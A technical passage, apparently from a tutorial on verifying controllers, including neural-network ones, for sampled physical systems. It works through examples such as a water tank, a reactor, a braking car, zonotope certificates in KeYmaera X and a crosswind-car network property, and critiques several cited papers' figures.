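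Computing the action also takes time. If the new outflow starts 5 seconds after the reading, the old one continues until then, and the new one lasts until 5 seconds after the next reading. The controller therefore relies on one reading for $T + 5$ seconds, which limits $T$ to 90 seconds. This assumes that the controller knows the old outflow. If the designer treats the old outflow as unknown, anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06 m³/s, the limit on $T$ drops by another 5 seconds, so it can be worth giving the network its previous action as an input.

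Finally, the pump may deliver slightly more or less than the controller commands. An error of 0.002 m³/s either way has the same effect as an inflow range that is 0.004 wider. With sensor error $e$, pump error $v$ and delay $\delta$, the formula becomes

$$T \;\le\; \frac{A\,(3-1-2e)}{0.06-0.02+2v} - \delta.$$

| Included in the calculation | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| Inflow range only | 100 s |
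| plus sensor error of 0.05 m | 95 s |
| plus computing delay of 5 s | 90 s |
| plus pump error of 0.002 m³/s | 81 s |

Reading the level more often cannot make up for a pump that is too small. If the pump can remove only 0.05 m³/s and the inflow stays at 0.06 m³/s, the level rises by 5 mm per second, and a tank at 2 m overflows after 200 seconds. If the pump's capacity is exactly 0.06 m³/s, the network must command full power whenever the level is 3 m. With a capacity of 0.08 m³/s, it could command slightly less and still prevent an overflow.

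### Where the disturbance range comes from

Physical limits are the safest starting point for the disturbance range. If the supply pump can deliver at most 0.06 m³/s, the inflow cannot exceed that rate, regardless of operator actions or weather. But physical limits are often much wider than the range of disturbances the plant normally experiences, and some disturbances have no useful physical limit.

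Plant records give narrower but less certain ranges. Suppose an engineer takes the highest inflow in 300 independent records as the upper limit. The chance that more than 1 per cent of future inflows exceed this limit is at most $0.99^{300}$, about 5 per cent. However, readings taken 20 seconds apart are far from independent, and a week of them may cover only a handful of separate weather events.

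Hazard analysis covers events that may be missing from the records. For example, an inlet valve could stick open and let in 0.09 m³/s. The engineer can include this event in the disturbance range, which requires a larger pump, or leave it to a separate safeguard such as an overflow pipe. If the engineer leaves it out of the range, the requirement should state that the guarantee does not cover a stuck valve.

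A disturbance range that is too wide can rule out every controller. If the engineer allows any inflow from 0 to 0.25 m³/s, the longest workable sampling interval is 16 seconds, so no controller that reads the level every 20 seconds can pass. *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen, Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) raises the same concern about a finished controller, which may be safe in its real environment but impossible to prove safe because the assumed range includes behaviour that never occurs.

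A range that is too narrow does more harm, because nothing fails during design. If the level is 3 m, the outflow is 0.06 m³/s and the inflow reaches 0.07 m³/s, the tank is 10 cm over its limit after 20 seconds. The proof does not apply to this tank, and only a check on the inflow during operation would detect the problem.

### Computing how much disturbance a plant tolerates

The tank formula can also be used to find the permissible inflow range from the sampling interval. With readings every 20 seconds, the level bound alone would permit a range 0.2 m³/s wide, but a pump with a capacity of 0.08 m³/s limits it to between 0 and 0.08 m³/s. An engineer can compare this range with the physical limits and the records to see how much margin is left.

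Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define this quantity for general systems and call it resilience. For a starting state $x$ and a specification $\psi$, it is

$$g_\psi(x) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every run from } x \text{ with disturbances of size at most } \varepsilon \text{ satisfies } \psi\},$$

and it is 0 if the run without any disturbance already violates $\psi$. A more common measure, robustness, is the distance between a given run and a violation. It does not take into account how the plant amplifies or damps a disturbance over time, whereas resilience does.

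For a linear system that must stay within linear limits, a linear program can compute the resilience exactly. The requirement must hold on every run, and so for infinitely many disturbances. Farkas' lemma reduces this to a finite condition, because a linear inequality holds for every disturbance in a box exactly when non-negative multiples of the box's inequalities imply it. For nonlinear systems, Saoud and colleagues either enclose the equations between linear ones or use a solver that searches for a violating disturbance, adjusting $\varepsilon$ until they find the threshold. In a cruise-control example, the enclosure gives a resilience of 0.0042 and the solver gives 0.0121. Both calculations use the same car and requirement, so a low figure may reflect a coarse method rather than a fragile system.

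These calculations treat time as a series of steps. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) extend the method to continuous time by computing a band around the undisturbed run that contains every disturbed one. In one example, an autonomous car must stay at least 3 m from a fire truck at a crossing for 10 seconds. Using simplified linear equations, Das and colleagues calculate that the car tolerates a velocity disturbance of up to 2.09 m/s. In a simulation with a disturbance of 3 m/s, the vehicles collided.

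Some published tolerances are too high, as a hand calculation shows. Saoud and colleagues report that a ring of nine rooms tolerates changes of ±2.23 °C in an outside temperature of 0 °C. The rooms start between 24 and 25 °C and must be between 21 and 22 °C after three steps. With the printed parameters, rooms at equal temperatures lose 4.5 per cent of that temperature per step, so rooms that start at 24 °C reach 20.9 °C with no disturbance, and the resilience as defined above is 0. Das and colleagues report a tolerance of 0.21 for a motor whose current must not become negative within 20 seconds. But the undisturbed current decays almost to zero in that time, so a small, steady negative disturbance pushes it below zero. Overstating a tolerance, as both papers do, is more dangerous than understating it. Simulating the rooms with no disturbance would have revealed the first error, and a single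 simulation of the motor with a steady extreme disturbance would have revealed the second.

When a learned controller's tolerance cannot be calculated exactly, a search can still bound it. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes a search for small changes in the system that make a trained controller violate its specification. Each change found this way sets an upper limit on the tolerance, whereas a sound resilience calculation gives a lower limit.

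### From tolerance to contract

If the tank tolerates any inflow from 0 to 0.08 m³/s, its contract can assume exactly that, and the plant upstream must guarantee it. Working out such assumptions is harder when two systems affect each other, because each one's guarantee depends on the other's. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, use resilience to find them:

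1. Treat the neighbour's influence on the first system as a disturbance, and compute the largest one under which the first system meets its specification.
2. Make this size the first system's assumption, and add a matching limit to the second system's guarantee.
3. Compute how much disturbance the second system tolerates with this stricter guarantee, and add a matching limit to the first system's guarantee.
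4. Repeat until neither guarantee changes.

If the procedure stops, the contracts are compatible and both specifications hold. For two systems, Monir and colleagues prove that the resulting assumptions are the largest possible among ranges centred on zero. With three or more systems, the designer must divide each system's tolerance among its neighbours, and a poor division can make the assumptions smaller than necessary.

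Their main example is a direct-current microgrid, a small power network, with two sources and three loads. Each of the five voltages must be within 45 V of 450 V at step 15. The computed assumptions allow each unit a different amount of influence from its neighbours:

| Unit | Role | Tolerated influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | load | ±36.33 |
| 2 | source | ±50.24 |
| 3 | source | ±51.17 |
| 4 | load | ±75.66 |
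| 5 | load | ±24.73 |

Unit 5, which has only one line to the rest of the grid, tolerates the least disturbance. In four simulations from random starting points, all the voltages were in the band at step 15. The original specification covers only that step, so the voltages may be outside the band before or after it. None of the units has a learned controller, but the procedure would also work for a unit controlled by a neural network if that unit's resilience could be computed.

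### Learning the range from driving records

Chen and colleagues start from a finished controller and look for an environment range that is narrow enough for the controller to pass and wide enough to contain the recorded behaviour. The range may depend on the state, which helps when the environment reacts to the controlled system. For instance, a driver 100 metres back may accelerate hard, but one about to hit the car in front probably will not.

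The method starts with a range set by the physical limits. A program called S-TaLiRo samples environment behaviours and searches for one that makes the controller violate its specification. If it finds one, a classifier draws a new boundary that keeps every recorded behaviour inside the range and excludes as many of the violating moments as it can. The search then repeats with the narrower range.

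In their driving example, an autonomous car changes lanes in front of a human driver. The records come from a database covering more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. With only physical limits on acceleration, the search found a case in which the human driver speeds up and blocks the lane change. After four rounds, it found no more violations. When the researchers removed the collision-avoidance constraint from the controller, the search found a collision, so the method could still detect a bad controller.

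The method risks circularity because it narrows the range precisely where the controller fails. Only the records prevent it from excluding real behaviour. If they include no aggressive drivers, the learned range may exclude such drivers too. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that new behaviour falls outside the range, but the proof assumes independent records from an unchanging distribution, and successive moments of one drive are not independent. They also use "verified" to mean only that a sampling program found no violation.

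### Worst case or probability

Critics object that worst-case ranges protect against combinations of events that hardly ever happen, and that the margins can leave no workable controller. Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues make this objection about errors in the plant model in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019). The usual approach takes the largest distance between the model's prediction and the real system's behaviour, over all possible controllers, and tightens every limit by that amount. They propose considering only the runs in which the real system violates its specification but the model does not, and measuring how close the model's prediction came to the limit in those runs.

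Suppose the tank model's prediction can be off by 0.3 m when the level is near 2 m, where the error does no harm. Suppose also that whenever the real tank overflows or runs low, the predicted level is within 0.05 m of the limit. The usual margin of 0.3 m reduces the longest interval from 100 to 70 seconds, but a margin of 0.05 m reduces it only to 95. The smaller margin is just as safe if it is correct. But Ghosh and colleagues estimate it by running the real system on sampled cases, so their guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

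The strength of such a guarantee depends on the number of samples. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses randomly drawn disturbance sequences to choose a controller together with the largest disturbance it tolerates. For a cruise-control task with limits on the engine and brake force, 10 sequences gave a tolerance of 0.039, but the guaranteed limit on the probability of a violation was 85.1 per cent. With 500 sequences, the tolerance fell to 0.0305 and the limit to 4.6 per cent, which still allows roughly one failure in 22 runs. Both limits hold with 99 per cent confidence. Small probabilities also add up over long periods. If 1 per cent of the tank's 20-second intervals broke the requirement, a violation would occur about every 33 minutes.

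The assumed distribution matters even more than the number of samples. Suppose the tank's inflow takes a new, independent random value between 0.02 and 0.06 m³/s every second. High and low values largely cancel out, so over 100 seconds the level typically drifts by about 6 cm from where the average inflow would leave it, compared with 1 m in the worst case. A designer who trusts this distribution could start at 2 m and wait about half an hour between readings, with a margin of four standard deviations. But rain can keep the inflow at its maximum for an hour, which would make the tank overflow. Unlike worst-case analysis, which requires only the range, a probabilistic guarantee also depends on a correct assumption about how long extreme values last.

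Designers can prove that the bound holds in some conditions and test it in the others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulation tests and manufacturers' guarantees into contracts that hold with a stated probability and confidence. Its example is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance measurements. The radar has a guaranteed error limit if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser has one if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three measurements are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera is wrong. The designers can prove this case and simulate only the others. If the proven case covers 80 per cent of driving and tests put an upper limit of 1 per cent on failures in the rest, the overall limit is 0.2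 per cent. This figure is only as reliable as the manufacturers' guarantees and the estimates of how often it rains or snows and how often the car ahead is too narrow.

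## Covering the time between samples and every later interval

The tank was easy to check because its level changes at a constant rate under each extreme inflow, so the worst value in any interval occurs at one of its ends. In most plants, the worst value can occur between samples. Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 60 °C, a sensor reads its temperature every 10 seconds, and no reading exceeds 59 °C. If the temperature can change by up to 0.2 °C per second, it can rise for 5 seconds after a reading, reach 60 °C, and be back at 59 °C for the next reading. With 15 seconds between readings, it could reach 60.5 °C.

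A plant can also meet the requirement throughout one interval but end it in a state from which no controller can meet the requirement in the next. An engineer has to rule out both problems before using a check of a single interval to draw conclusions about a year of operation.

### Between two readings

The reactor figures follow from a general rule. If two consecutive readings are $y_0$ and $y_1$, and the variable changes at a rate of at most $L$, then at every moment between them

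$$y(t) \;\le\; \frac{y_0+y_1}{2} + \frac{LT}{2}.$$

A limit of 60 °C therefore holds if every reading is at least $LT/2$ below it. This method needs only one number about the plant, the rate bound $L$, but the bound has to be valid for every action and disturbance. If a dose of reagent can heat the tank by 1.5 °C almost at once, there is no useful rate bound, and the engineer has to add the 1.5 °C to the margin separately.

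Plants with a single state variable often need no margin. Suppose a larger disturbance always makes the variable rise faster or fall more slowly. Then the run with the disturbance at its maximum throughout stays above every other run from the same start. The action and the disturbance are both constant in that run, so the variable's rate of change depends only on its value. The variable therefore cannot reverse direction, because it would have to move the opposite way at a value it had already passed. Its highest value must then occur at a reading. The heated room works this way, which is why it was enough to calculate its temperature at the end of the half hour.

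This argument fails with two state variables. A drone that is initially climbing at 1 m/s, with a constant downward acceleration of 4 m/s², returns to its starting height after half a second but rises 12.5 cm above it in between.

The most general remedy is to enclose the solutions of the differential equation by computing a set that contains every possible state during the whole interval. This can be done by hand for the heated room. It starts at 12 °C with the heater off, and the outside air may be anywhere from −20 to 50 °C. A first guess is that the room stays between 10.3 and 14 °C for the next half hour. Within that range its temperature changes by between −3.4 and +3.97 °C per hour, so in half an hour it can fall no lower than 10.3 °C and rise no higher than 13.99 °C. The guess is therefore correct. The argument is not circular, because the temperature would have to reach the edge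 of the range before leaving it, and at these rates it cannot get past the edge within the half hour. The true minimum is about 10.4 °C, so the computed lower bound is about 0.1 °C too low.

Tools automate this for larger plants. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, by Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues, uses a tool called CORA, which returns a set of states for each time point and for each open interval between two points. If every state in every set is within the bound, the plant stays within it too. Their program proposes a controller, computes these sets and, if the check fails, extracts a problematic starting state and disturbance, which it adds to the simulations for the next proposal. A failed check can be a false alarm, because the sets also contain states that the plant cannot reach. Shorter time steps usually make the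 sets smaller but require more computation.

### The braking condition

A car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 m from a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It travels about 2 m in the next 0.1 seconds, so it meets a no-collision requirement for that interval whatever the controller does. But it needs 40 m to stop, so even if it brakes fully from now on, it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

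The repeatable condition adds up what the car needs. With speed $v$ and acceleration $a$, it travels $vT + aT^2/2$ during the interval and ends with speed $v+aT$. If it then brakes at the maximum rate $b$, it travels another $(v+aT)^2/(2b)$ before it stops. The controller may choose $a$ only if

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

For $v = 20$ m/s, $T = 0.1$ s and $b = 5$ m/s², the required gap depends on the action as follows.

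| Acceleration in the coming interval | Required gap |
|---|---|
| +1 m/s² | 42.4 m |
| 0 | 42.0 m |
| −2.5 m/s² | 41.0 m |
| −5 m/s² (full braking) | 40.0 m |

The table gives the action limits for this speed. At 41 m, for example, the controller must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder. The formula assumes the car is still moving at the end of the interval. If it stops earlier, the required gap is its stopping distance, $v^2/(2|a|)$. The time between readings needs no extra margin, because the gap keeps shrinking as long as the car moves forward, so it is smallest at the end of the interval.

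For full braking, the terms with $T$ cancel and the condition becomes $\text{gap} \ge v^2/(2b)$. Whenever this holds, the controller has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a state where it holds again.

The same condition applies to trains, with more complicated physics. *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, 2023) presents a controller that Kabra verified with Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer for the US Federal Railroad Administration's train model. The train must stop before a given point on the track. It may drive freely only if the remaining distance exceeds what it would need to accelerate for one control cycle, about a second, and then brake to a stop. Otherwise it must brake.

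A train's speed between control decisions is hard to bound because slope and curvature change along the track and the air brakes take time to build up pressure. The slope during the next cycle depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. Kabra avoids this circular dependence by first assuming the steepest slope allowed anywhere on the track, which gives an upper limit on the speed. That speed limits how much the slope can change within one cycle, and the resulting smaller slope gives a lower upper limit on the speed. The proof also assumes that the brakes are stronger than the pull of the steepest slope, since otherwise no stopping distance exists.

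If the obstacle can move, the gap must also cover the distance it travels while the robot stops. In the invariant used by *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), a robot moving at speed $v$ and braking at $b$ needs $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, and an obstacle with top speed $V$ can approach by $Vv/b$ in that time. For example, if the robot moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², and a pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, the gap must be 1 m for the robot's stopping distance and 1.5 m for the pedestrian's approach, plus the allowance for the sampling interval. The invariant guarantees that no collision happens while the robot is moving, but a pedestrian can still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

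### Invariant sets and the inductive proof

The states with $\text{gap} \ge v^2/(2b)$ are an example of an invariant set. For a general plant, let $S$ be a set of states, and suppose that three conditions hold:

1. **Start.** The state at the first reading is in $S$.
2. **During.** From any state in $S$, the controller's action keeps the variable within its bound until the next reading, under every allowed environment behaviour.
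3. **End.** The state at the next reading is again in $S$.

It follows by induction that the variable stays within its bound forever. The state is in $S$ at the first reading, and if it is in $S$ at reading $k$, the end condition guarantees that it is in $S$ at reading $k+1$. It is therefore in $S$ at every reading. Any moment $t$ lies in some interval between two readings, and because that interval began in $S$, the condition on the interval guarantees that the variable is within its bound at $t$.

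The proof allows the state to leave $S$ between readings, as long as it stays within the bound and returns to $S$ by the next reading. This condition is weaker than the usual definition of an invariant set, and the reactor with doses needs the weaker version. Its set was "at most 58 °C at a reading", and a dose could raise the temperature to 59.5 °C before the jacket cooled the reactor again. If the designer insisted that the temperature never exceed 58 °C, the controller would have to keep the readings at or below 56.5 °C for no gain in safety.

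Induction also assumes that the conditions for one interval hold in all the others. If rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 to 67 m, so a car at the edge of the old set is far outside the new one.

The standard way to find such a set is a recursion that starts with all states within the bound, removes those from which no action leads back into the set, and repeats until a round removes nothing. For the car, the first round removes the states from which a collision within one interval is unavoidable, the second removes those from which a collision within two intervals is unavoidable, and so on. With speeds up to 20 m/s, this takes 40 rounds, because the car needs up to 4 seconds, or 40 intervals, to stop. Without a speed limit, the recursion never finishes.

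A designer can instead choose a simple backup controller, such as full braking, and use the set of states from which it would keep the plant safe. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) takes this approach and computes the set with the backup action held constant between readings, so the set is valid for the sampled loop. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the designer can also use the set of states in which a robust MPC program has a solution, if the program's constraints are suitably tightened and its prediction must end in an invariant set.

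### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns membership of the set into a single number. The designer picks a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, and requires at every moment that

$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The value of $h$ may fall, but only slowly near zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. For the reactor, take $h = 60 - y$ and $\alpha(h) = 0.1\,h$ per second. The temperature may then rise at 0.2 °C per second when it is 58 °C, at 0.1 when it is 59 °C, and not at all at 60 °C.

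A sampled controller can impose this condition only when it takes a reading. If it allows a rise of 0.2 °C per second at 58 °C and holds that action for 20 seconds, the reactor reaches 62 °C. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) therefore seeks stricter conditions at the readings that ensure safety for the whole interval, with the smallest margin possible because a larger one can require more control effort. Some earlier methods proved safety for a slightly enlarged set, which permits small violations of the original bound. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* develops a condition that keeps the state within the original set.

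Another option is to compare the values of $h$ at successive readings. The discrete-time condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) \;\ge\; h(x_k) - \gamma(h(x_k)), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(s) \le s \ \text{ for } s \ge 0.$$

If $h$ may lose at most half its value in each interval, for example, it never becomes negative at a reading. But the condition does not restrict $h$ between readings. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, cover the time between readings by adding to the right-hand side a margin $\delta$ of at least $T$ times the largest rate of change of $h$. They prove safety at all times with the same induction as above.

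For the reactor with readings every 10 seconds, $\delta$ is 2 °C, so every reading after the first must be at most 58 °C. The earlier rate bound gave 59 °C. The two differ because Tan and colleagues allow the first reading to be at the limit, so the whole margin must come from the later reading. If the first reading also has a margin, half of $\delta$ on each is enough.

Choosing $\gamma$ to make the approach to the limit smoother also narrows the operating range. If $h$ is allowed to lose all its value in one interval before the margin is added, the reactor can run steadily at 58 °C. If $h$ is allowed to lose only half, the reactor can run steadily only at 56 °C or below.

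The method predicts the state at the next reading exactly, and its plant model includes no disturbances. In practice a program approximates the prediction, for instance by numerical integration, so an engineer would have to increase $\delta$ to cover the prediction error and the disturbances. Tan and colleagues also prove that a system outside the safe set returns to it, because $h$ then rises by more than $\delta$ in every interval. In the reactor $h$ cannot rise that fast, since the temperature can change by at most 2 °C in 10 seconds.

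### Variables that respond only through a second quantity

The reactor's jacket affects the temperature directly, but a car's brakes affect the gap only by changing the speed. If the designer takes $h = \text{gap}$, its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so the condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ does not constrain the controller's current action. Control engineers say the gap has relative degree two because they must differentiate it twice before the action appears.

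High-order barrier functions apply the condition twice. With linear functions and a coefficient $p$, the first application requires $v \le p \cdot \text{gap}$. The second treats $p\cdot\text{gap} - v$ as a new barrier, whose rate of change contains the acceleration. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023) give the general theorem in *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet*. It states that if the system starts where all the functions in the chain are non-negative, and the action satisfies the last condition at every moment, the system stays there.

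The coefficients are easy to get wrong. With $p = 0.5$ per second, a car at 20 m/s may let the gap shrink to 40 m, which is exactly its stopping distance. But the second condition then requires braking at $pv = 10$ m/s², twice the car's maximum. To stay within 5 m/s² at this speed, $p$ must be at most 0.25, and the car must keep 80 m away. The barrier $h = \text{gap} - v^2/(2b)$ needs only 40 m because it subtracts the stopping distance directly, and at $h=0$ it requires exactly full braking.

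Tan and colleagues offer their condition as a simpler alternative, since the exact position at the next reading always depends on the action. A crude model can lose this dependence, because it may predict the next gap as $\text{gap} - vT$, without the term $aT^2/2$. Even with that term, the action may have too little effect, since full braking changes the gap by only 2.5 cm in 0.1 seconds. With $h = \text{gap}$, the margin $\delta$ is about 2.1 m for a car 5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Full braking makes the next gap 3.0 m, so the condition can hold for this interval. In the following interval no action can satisfy it, and the car crashes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only if a suitable action exists in every state of the safe set, and that isn't true for $h = \text{gap}$. A designer who uses barrier functions still has to find an invariant set first.

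Liu and colleagues build high-order barrier functions into a learned controller. The last layer of their network solves a small optimisation problem to select the action that best fits the preceding layers' output while satisfying the barrier conditions. Training can adjust the coefficients along with the rest of the network, which makes the controller less cautious than it would be with fixed coefficients. The layer imposes the conditions only at each reading and holds the action until the next one, but the theorem requires the conditions to hold at every moment. The guarantee for a real sampled controller therefore also needs a margin for the time between readings.

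### Proving a computed set in differential dynamic logic

Few plants have an invariant set with a formula as short as $v^2/(2b)$. Numerical tools can compute sets for more complicated plants, but they round every operation, and their code is too complex to verify with reasonable effort. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) treat the computed set as an unproven claim and check it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic.

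This logic describes programs that interact with differential equations. In it, the safety of the braking car becomes

$$g \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} \;\rightarrow\; \big[\,(\mathit{ctrl};\ t:=0;\ \{g'=-v,\ v'=a,\ t'=1\ \&\ t\le T \wedge v\ge 0\})^*\,\big]\; g \ge 0.$$

Here $g$ is the gap. The program in square brackets runs the controller, resets a clock and lets the car move according to its equations for at most $T$. The star repeats this any number of times. The brackets mean that $g \ge 0$ must hold after every possible run. Because the motion may stop at any moment up to $T$, these runs include every moment between readings. A simple controller for this program is

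$$\mathit{ctrl} \;\equiv\; \Big(?\big(g \ge vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2b}\big);\ a := A\Big) \ \cup\ \big(a := -b\big).$$

The question mark denotes a test, and $\cup$ denotes a free choice. The car may accelerate at a fixed rate $A \ge 0$ if the gap passes the test, and it may always brake.

Hellwig and colleagues replace this controller with a control envelope, the set of all permitted pairs of state and action. At each reading the program picks any action that the envelope allows. A proof for this program covers every controller that stays within the envelope, including a neural network, however it was trained. The proof's two premises are that, from every pair in the envelope, the plant stays within its bounds throughout the interval and ends in a state for which the envelope allows at least one action. KeYmaera X derives safety for any number of intervals from these premises.

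The state may leave the invariant set between readings. In the appendix to their preprint, Hellwig and colleagues therefore use the induction hypothesis that the rest of the current interval is safe and ends with the state in the set. This holds at every moment, not only at the readings.

The first step of the published program tests only whether the chosen action would be allowed in some state, which may not be the current one. Taken literally, this would let the proof begin outside the safe set. Hellwig and colleagues fix this in the slides of a November 2025 talk by testing the action against the current state. An engineer must still check that every intended starting state has a permitted action, because the theorem is trivially true for a state that has none.

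### From a numerical set to a certificate

The sets in this method are zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors, the columns of a matrix $G$, and contains every point $c + G\lambda$ whose coefficients $\lambda$ all lie between −1 and 1. Two perpendicular vectors give a rectangle, and a third cuts off two of its corners' worth of sharpness by adding a pair of sides. Linear maps and sums turn zonotopes into other zonotopes, so programs can track them cheaply even with many state variables. The method then has four steps:

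1. An optimisation program searches for the largest zonotope that meets the conditions for an invariant set, using ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A further program converts the result to exact fractions.
2. KeYmaera X proves an enclosure of the plant's motion over one interval. The enclosure is a Taylor model: a polynomial that approximates the solution, plus an error band that widens with time. The proof shows that the edges of the band move outwards faster than the true solution can drift from the polynomial.
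3. The proof rules replace the polynomial by its linear part and add the remainder to the error. This gives one zonotope that contains all states at the next reading and another that contains all states during the interval.
4. The prover checks that the first of these lies inside the invariant set and the second inside the bounds.

The last step is the most expensive if the prover uses its general method, quantifier elimination, whose running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Typical zonotopes here have ten to twenty vectors, which is too many. Hellwig and colleagues use a witness instead. To show that the zonotope with centre $c$ and matrix $G$ lies inside the one with centre $b$ and matrix $H$, it is enough to find a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\beta$ such that

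$$H\Gamma = G, \qquad b - c = H\beta, \qquad \|(\Gamma,\beta)\|_\infty \le 1.$$

In one dimension, for example, the interval from −0.5 to 0.7 has centre 0.1 and half-width 0.6. It lies inside the interval from −1 to 1, and the witness is $\Gamma = 0.6$ and $\beta = -0.1$, whose absolute values add up to 0.7. A fast linear program finds the witness but doesn't guarantee that it is correct, and the prover only has to check the arithmetic. Floating-point answers are slightly off, so the rule allows a small error in the first equation and tightens the last inequality to compensate.

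The method has two published examples, both with a sampling interval of 0.1. In the first, a force of at most 1 newton moves a 1 kg mass along a line, and the mass must stay within 1 m of the centre and below 1 m/s. This is the braking problem with a wall on each side, and the mass needs half a metre to stop from full speed. The second is a jet engine model with a cubic equation, in which the mass flow and the pressure rise must both stay within ±0.2.

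The enclosure for the mass has a position error of only about a ten-millionth of a metre after one interval. However, the example allows disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s, enough to move the mass by 1 cm in that time. The plant model in the logic has no disturbance term, so the proof covers only the undisturbed mass.

For the jet engine, the error band is much wider, about 0.029 after one interval, or a seventh of the limit of 0.2. The printed polynomial also has the wrong sign in its quadratic term, so it fits a mirror image of the engine in which both state variables and the input change sign. Since the limits are symmetric, the result could carry over to the engine as printed, but only if the invariant set is also mirrored.

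Hellwig and colleagues report no running times, and they judged from a plot that the zonotopes were contained, although their witness rule could prove it formally. In the talk, they call the method a proof of concept that still requires transferring results between the tools by hand. The proof for the train controller was complete, but it took 2,545 lines of instructions to the prover. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reduces this kind of labour with a program that fills in the missing conditions of a control envelope from the designer's sketch.

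A proof by hand is also easier to reuse. The braking condition holds for any speed, braking rate and sampling interval, so an engineer who changes the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds only has to insert the new number. A zonotope certificate applies to one plant with fixed parameter values, so the same change requires a new set and a new proof.

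## Turning the system requirement into a property of the network

A proof about a control envelope covers every controller that always outputs a permitted action. To apply the proof to a trained network, an engineer has to show that the network always does this. A network property is a statement about only the network's inputs and outputs that is enough to ensure the requirement on the whole system.

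For the water tank, the network property is that the network's outflow lies within the action limits at every water level from 1 to 3 m. The property does not include the inflow because the limits already allow for it.

### Splitting the proof

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write a complete system as $\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{S}(\mathcal{N}))$: a network $\mathcal{N}$ inside conventional software $\mathcal{S}$, which acts on the physical world $\mathcal{W}$. To prove a safety requirement $\Phi$ for this system, they look for a network property $\psi$ such that

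$$\psi(\mathcal{N}) \quad\wedge\quad \forall f.\ \big(\psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{S}(f)))\big).$$

The right-hand part is the claim that every controller with property $\psi$ makes the system safe, and the left-hand part is the claim that the trained network has this property. Together they imply that the actual system is safe.

The split is useful because the two parts need different tools. An interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof as a person builds it, can handle the plant's equations and an induction over unlimited time, but it works poorly on large networks. As of 2022, recent studies using the prover Coq (now called Rocq) had covered networks of only 10 or 20 nodes. Specialised network verifiers can handle far larger networks, but they don't model the plant.

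An engineer who retrains the network only has to check $\psi$ again. If the plant changes, the engineer has to redo the system proof but doesn't have to recheck the network if the same $\psi$ is still sufficient. VerSAILLE, an earlier method for collision avoidance, splits the problem the same way, but according to Daggitt and colleagues, its users combine the two results by hand.

Finding $\psi$ requires knowledge of the plant. The usual method is to attempt the system proof with an unknown controller and note which assumptions about the controller the proof requires.

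### The crosswind car

Daggitt and colleagues adapt their main example from a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990 with a conventional controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 units. The controller receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement is that the car never be more than 3 units from the centre of the road.

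Let $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ be the car's previous, current and next positions. In the last step the car moved $p'-p$, which is its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. Both carry over into the next step, apart from the controller's change $c$ and a wind shift $\delta$. Therefore

$$p'' = p' + (p'-p) + c + \delta = c + 2p' - p + \delta.$$

The controller does not know the positions, only the readings $s = p + e$ and $s' = p' + e'$, where $e$ and $e'$ are the sensor errors. Substituting the readings gives

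$$p'' = (c + 2s' - s) + (e - 2e') + \delta.$$

The sensor errors contribute at most $0.25 + 2 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, and the wind shift contributes at most 1. That leaves 1.25 of the 3 units, so the network property is

$$|s'| \le 3.25 \ \wedge\ |s| \le 3.25 \ \Rightarrow\ |c + 2s' - s| < 1.25.$$

The expression $2s'-s$ is where the car would be at the next step if its position changed by the same amount as it did between the last two readings. The controller's output $c$ has to cancel that predicted position to within 1.25 units. For instance, after readings of 1 and then 2, the prediction is 3, so $c$ must be between −4.25 and −1.75.

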